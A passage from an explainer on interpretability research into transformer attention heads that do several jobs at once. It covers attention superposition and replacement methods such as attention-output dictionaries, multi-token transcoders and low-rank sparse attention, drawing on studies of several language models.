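These three behaviours covered most of the examples they examined. To check whether the head processes them differently, they collected its queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens with the largest outputs, and plotted each set along the directions in which it varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because a direction with a lot of variation need not affect the attention score.

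A more direct test would be to find three new heads that each do one of the jobs and together reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues hope someone will do this.

Separating the head's jobs doesn't fully describe any of them. The head stops attending strongly after the year 1986, which neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown.

### Why a neuron can't do the same

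A neuron in a feed-forward network can also respond to several unrelated things, but its output is always a number times the same fixed vector u. If its activation is 2 for both years and split words, it adds 2u to the hidden state in both cases. Later layers can't distinguish the two cases unless other neurons provide more information. When a network represents more things than it has separate directions by having them share directions, this is called superposition.

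Suppose a head writes a vector r when it attends to the "1" of a year, and another vector t, at right angles to r, when it attends to the first part of a split word. A later head that reads only direction r will respond to the year but not to the word. With d_v = 64, a head can write in up to 64 directions at right angles to one another. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore do several jobs without superposition, though they don't know whether this one does.

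The jobs still share one set of attention weights at each query position. This probably matters little for the year head, because its jobs use different query tokens (a line break, the end of a word or three digits). If two jobs used the same query token, more attention for one would leave less for the other, because softmax makes the weights sum to 1.

### How common mixed heads are

Heads that serve several operations seem to be common. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B by the operation it served, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. With attention sinks excluded, almost every head served a mixture of operations, and in the median head the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the attention.

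This figure depends on how finely one divides the operations. A head with one broad function could look mixed if that function falls into several categories. The passages also all came from fiction, so they were unlikely to reveal that a head specialises in something like computer code.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 using the ten features most closely tied to each head's output. The paper warns that a head with several roles may appear to have only one under this narrow test.

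### A head with one broad job

Kamath and colleagues studied a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option. Luger and colleagues later found no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which the head was most active. But its other uses seemed related, unlike those of the year head.

The head helped the model state whether a passage was positive or negative in one text, and keep track of two speakers in a dialogue in another. In each case, a feature at the key position marked some content as relevant, and a feature at the query position indicated that the model was about to produce such content. The head then copied the marked content. Luger and colleagues describe the head's purpose as helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention.

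It is hard to tell whether this is one job or many similar ones. The kind of plot that separated the year head's jobs showed a single continuous cloud for this head. But different texts activated entirely different features. For example, the query feature for answering a multiple-choice question never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment.

Luger and colleagues therefore examined the head's weights. They multiplied the "correct answer" feature by W_K and looked for other features that produced similar keys. The closest ones also marked relevant content, even though they were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the hidden states. Similar keys suggest a shared mechanism, because a query that matches one will also match the other. Comparing scores would give stronger evidence, since re-expressing a head's queries and keys can change how similar two keys are without changing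 the scores. For the year head, by contrast, the features that matched a year feature most strongly were all about years.

The researchers who studied the multiple-choice head think it probably has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced. They have examined only a handful of texts, and their description of the head isn't precise enough to predict where it will attend in a new text.

### How many dimensions a match needs

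Such a head is hard to describe partly because its queries and keys may use many dimensions. Even simple matching can need more than one. Suppose a head has to match each of n tokens with itself, as literal induction does. If d_k = 1, each query and key is a single number. Every positive query scores highest with the largest key, and every negative query with the smallest, so the head can pick out at most two tokens.

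With d_k = 2, we can space the tokens evenly around a circle and give each one a query and a key of length 1 that point to its place. Each query now matches its own key best. Its dot product with that key is 1, and its lead over the next-best key is

1 − cos(360° / n)

Suppose a head has two dimensions and its keys are unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle. When a unit query points in the same direction as one key, that key's dot product exceeds the next highest by 0.29 for 8 tokens but only 0.002 for 100. Longer vectors would widen this lead, but extra dimensions are more effective. With 100 dimensions, all 100 keys can be at right angles to one another, which makes the lead 1.

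Literal induction is high-dimensional but easy to describe, because the same rule applies to every token. A head is harder to describe when it uses many dimensions without an obvious rule connecting them, which may be true of the multiple-choice head.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to reproduce the attention patterns of real heads by adding up one-dimensional feature pairs, each with one query direction and one key direction. They couldn't get close to the original patterns with a reasonably small number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't help. The researchers suspect that the one-dimensional design is at fault, but they can't rule out a problem with training.

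Luger and colleagues think that most jobs may need two to six dimensions, which would be manageable, but that some may need nearly as many as the head has. Lee and colleagues found nine or ten directions for matching an object's identity, which falls between the two.

### Jobs spread over several heads

When a layer spreads its jobs over several heads, researchers call this attention superposition. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that it happens but knew of "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would count a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear from several together. The heads that jointly decide where to break a line don't qualify, because each makes sense alone.

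Jermyn and colleagues had already found indirect evidence for attention superposition. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could use any mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They called this a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

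They also found signs of sharing across layers. A dictionary trained on the values of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same accuracy. But they chose those layers because both contained clear induction heads. Two heads with similar functions in different layers could produce the same reduction without either depending on the other.

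He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, measured how many original heads account for 90% of each unit in another kind of replacement. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about half of the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more. One unit that performs induction for the word "you" drew almost equally on two heads. Both were already recognisable as induction heads, so they seem more likely to be doing the same job than combining to do one that neither does alone.

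*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple parts that could each span all six heads of a layer. In the second layer, one part of W_Q and one part of W_K together directed attention to the previous few tokens in several heads. Removing that part of W_Q greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other part of W_Q had no noticeable effect on attention to those tokens.

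The heads also seemed to read mostly different information from the recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that several heads may attend to these tokens because together they can read more than one head could. This is good evidence that attention to recent tokens has a common source in several heads.

It doesn't meet the standard set by Luger and colleagues, however, because one of the heads, viewed alone, is easy to recognise as a previous-token head. The two parts are also active on at least 96% of tokens, so they direct attention mainly by distance rather than content. Another behaviour, which linked verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there", depended more on content and was less widely spread. It was strong in one head, weaker in a second and negligible in the others.

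Bushnaq and colleagues use the term "attention superposition" only for a layer that spreads its computations over a smaller number of heads. They don't apply it to their own finding, where they say the computations need not outnumber the heads.

### Dictionaries trained on attention outputs

If heads are the wrong units, one can try to replace them with better ones. The simplest method is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of an attention layer. The autoencoder describes the sum of all the heads' outputs as a combination of a few features, so it can find a feature even if several heads contribute to it.

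This method does not change the original attention patterns or explain how the model produced them. Jermyn and colleagues also note that the heads contributing to a feature in such a dictionary vary from text to text.

Large dictionaries of this kind often contain many dead features, which never become active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) identifies a likely cause. Attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for hidden states and feed-forward outputs. Features that start in random directions therefore point partly into space that attention outputs barely use.

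Wang and colleagues initialised the features inside the space that the outputs occupy, and switched to an optimiser designed for features that are rarely active. In a dictionary with a million features for Llama 3.1 8B, these changes reduced the share of dead features from 87% to less than 1% and made the reconstruction more accurate.

### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder, the replacement that Jermyn and colleagues trained, also describes where information comes from. It detects features at the key positions, moves them with an attention pattern, and writes the result at the query position. Each feature has its own pattern, which is a fixed mixture of the patterns of the layer's original heads:

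m_1 A_1 + m_2 A_2 + … + m_H A_H

Here A_h is the attention pattern of head h, and each feature has its own numbers m_1 to m_H, which are set in training. Suppose two heads put weights of 0.6 and 0.2 on a position, and a feature has m_1 = 0.5 and m_2 = 1. The feature's weight on that position is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the feature's activation at that position is 2, the transcoder adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 times the feature's output vector at the query position.

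In an 18-layer model, many of the 100,000 features had attention patterns that made sense. One attended to whatever was surprising, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. The method takes the heads' original attention patterns as given, so it can show which mixture of heads moved a feature but not why those heads attended where they did.

### Low-rank sparse attention

He et al. trained new queries and keys. Their method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones. Each small head reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and only the 64 most active heads contribute at each position.

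The queries and keys keep the original 64 dimensions. When He and colleagues gave them fewer, accuracy fell sharply, even with the total number of parameters held constant. To save parameters, each group of 64 small heads therefore shares the same queries and keys, which leaves 96 different attention patterns per layer. He and colleagues acknowledge that each group closely resembles an ordinary head, except that only some of its outputs are active at a time.

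Lorsa left 11.3% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained when its queries and keys started out random, 11.2% when they started from those of the original heads, and 12.4% when they were kept fixed to those of the original heads. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns something the original patterns lack. The gain is small, though, which suggests that fixed patterns are not the main source of error. Dictionaries trained on attention outputs have a lower error than Lorsa, but their task is easier because they receive the output they must reconstruct.

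The small heads can be quite specific. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36 + 62 =", three of them retrieve information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In an automated test of how well descriptions predicted behaviour, Lorsa did better than output dictionaries in six comparisons, worse in three and about the same in fifteen.

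Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa with transcoders for the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-1.7B. It lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to each small head's attention. Because it applies the feature-pair method to the replacement units rather than the original heads, it explains why the replacement attends to a position. The original model may have attended there for a different reason.

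### What the replacements leave out

All three methods give each feature a single output direction, but they get their attention patterns from different places:

| Method | Source of the attention pattern | What remains high-dimensional |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of attention outputs | Original heads, unchanged | The original queries and keys |
| Multi-token transcoder | Fixed mixtures of the original patterns | The original queries and keys |
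| Lorsa | Newly trained queries and keys | The new queries and keys |

The single output direction is also a limitation. A head that copies any repeated word needs many output directions, so these methods have to divide its job among many features. He and colleagues found separate small heads for induction on last names, on abbreviations, on Italian text and on the word "you". Luger and colleagues think such behaviours may be easier to understand without dividing them up.

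Jermyn and colleagues tried to recombine features into natural groups by merging those that used similar mixtures of heads. Group sizes varied smoothly from small to large, so there was no obvious point at which to stop merging. They had expected many small groups for narrow associations and a few large ones for general copying.

Bushnaq and colleagues split the original weight matrices into parts instead of replacing the layer. They train the parts so that each text needs only a few of them and removing any combination of the others has little effect. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of parts, as it is with feature pairs, but the parts come from the model's own weights.

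With all the parts active, the prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the parts that the method considered relevant at each position raised the error to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Searching harder for damaging combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts to remove also made the results much worse, so some of those parts evidently still matter.

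Luger and colleagues suggest trying replacement methods on a few early heads that people already understand. The year head would be a useful test, because a successful method should separate its three jobs without splitting each one into dozens of pieces.
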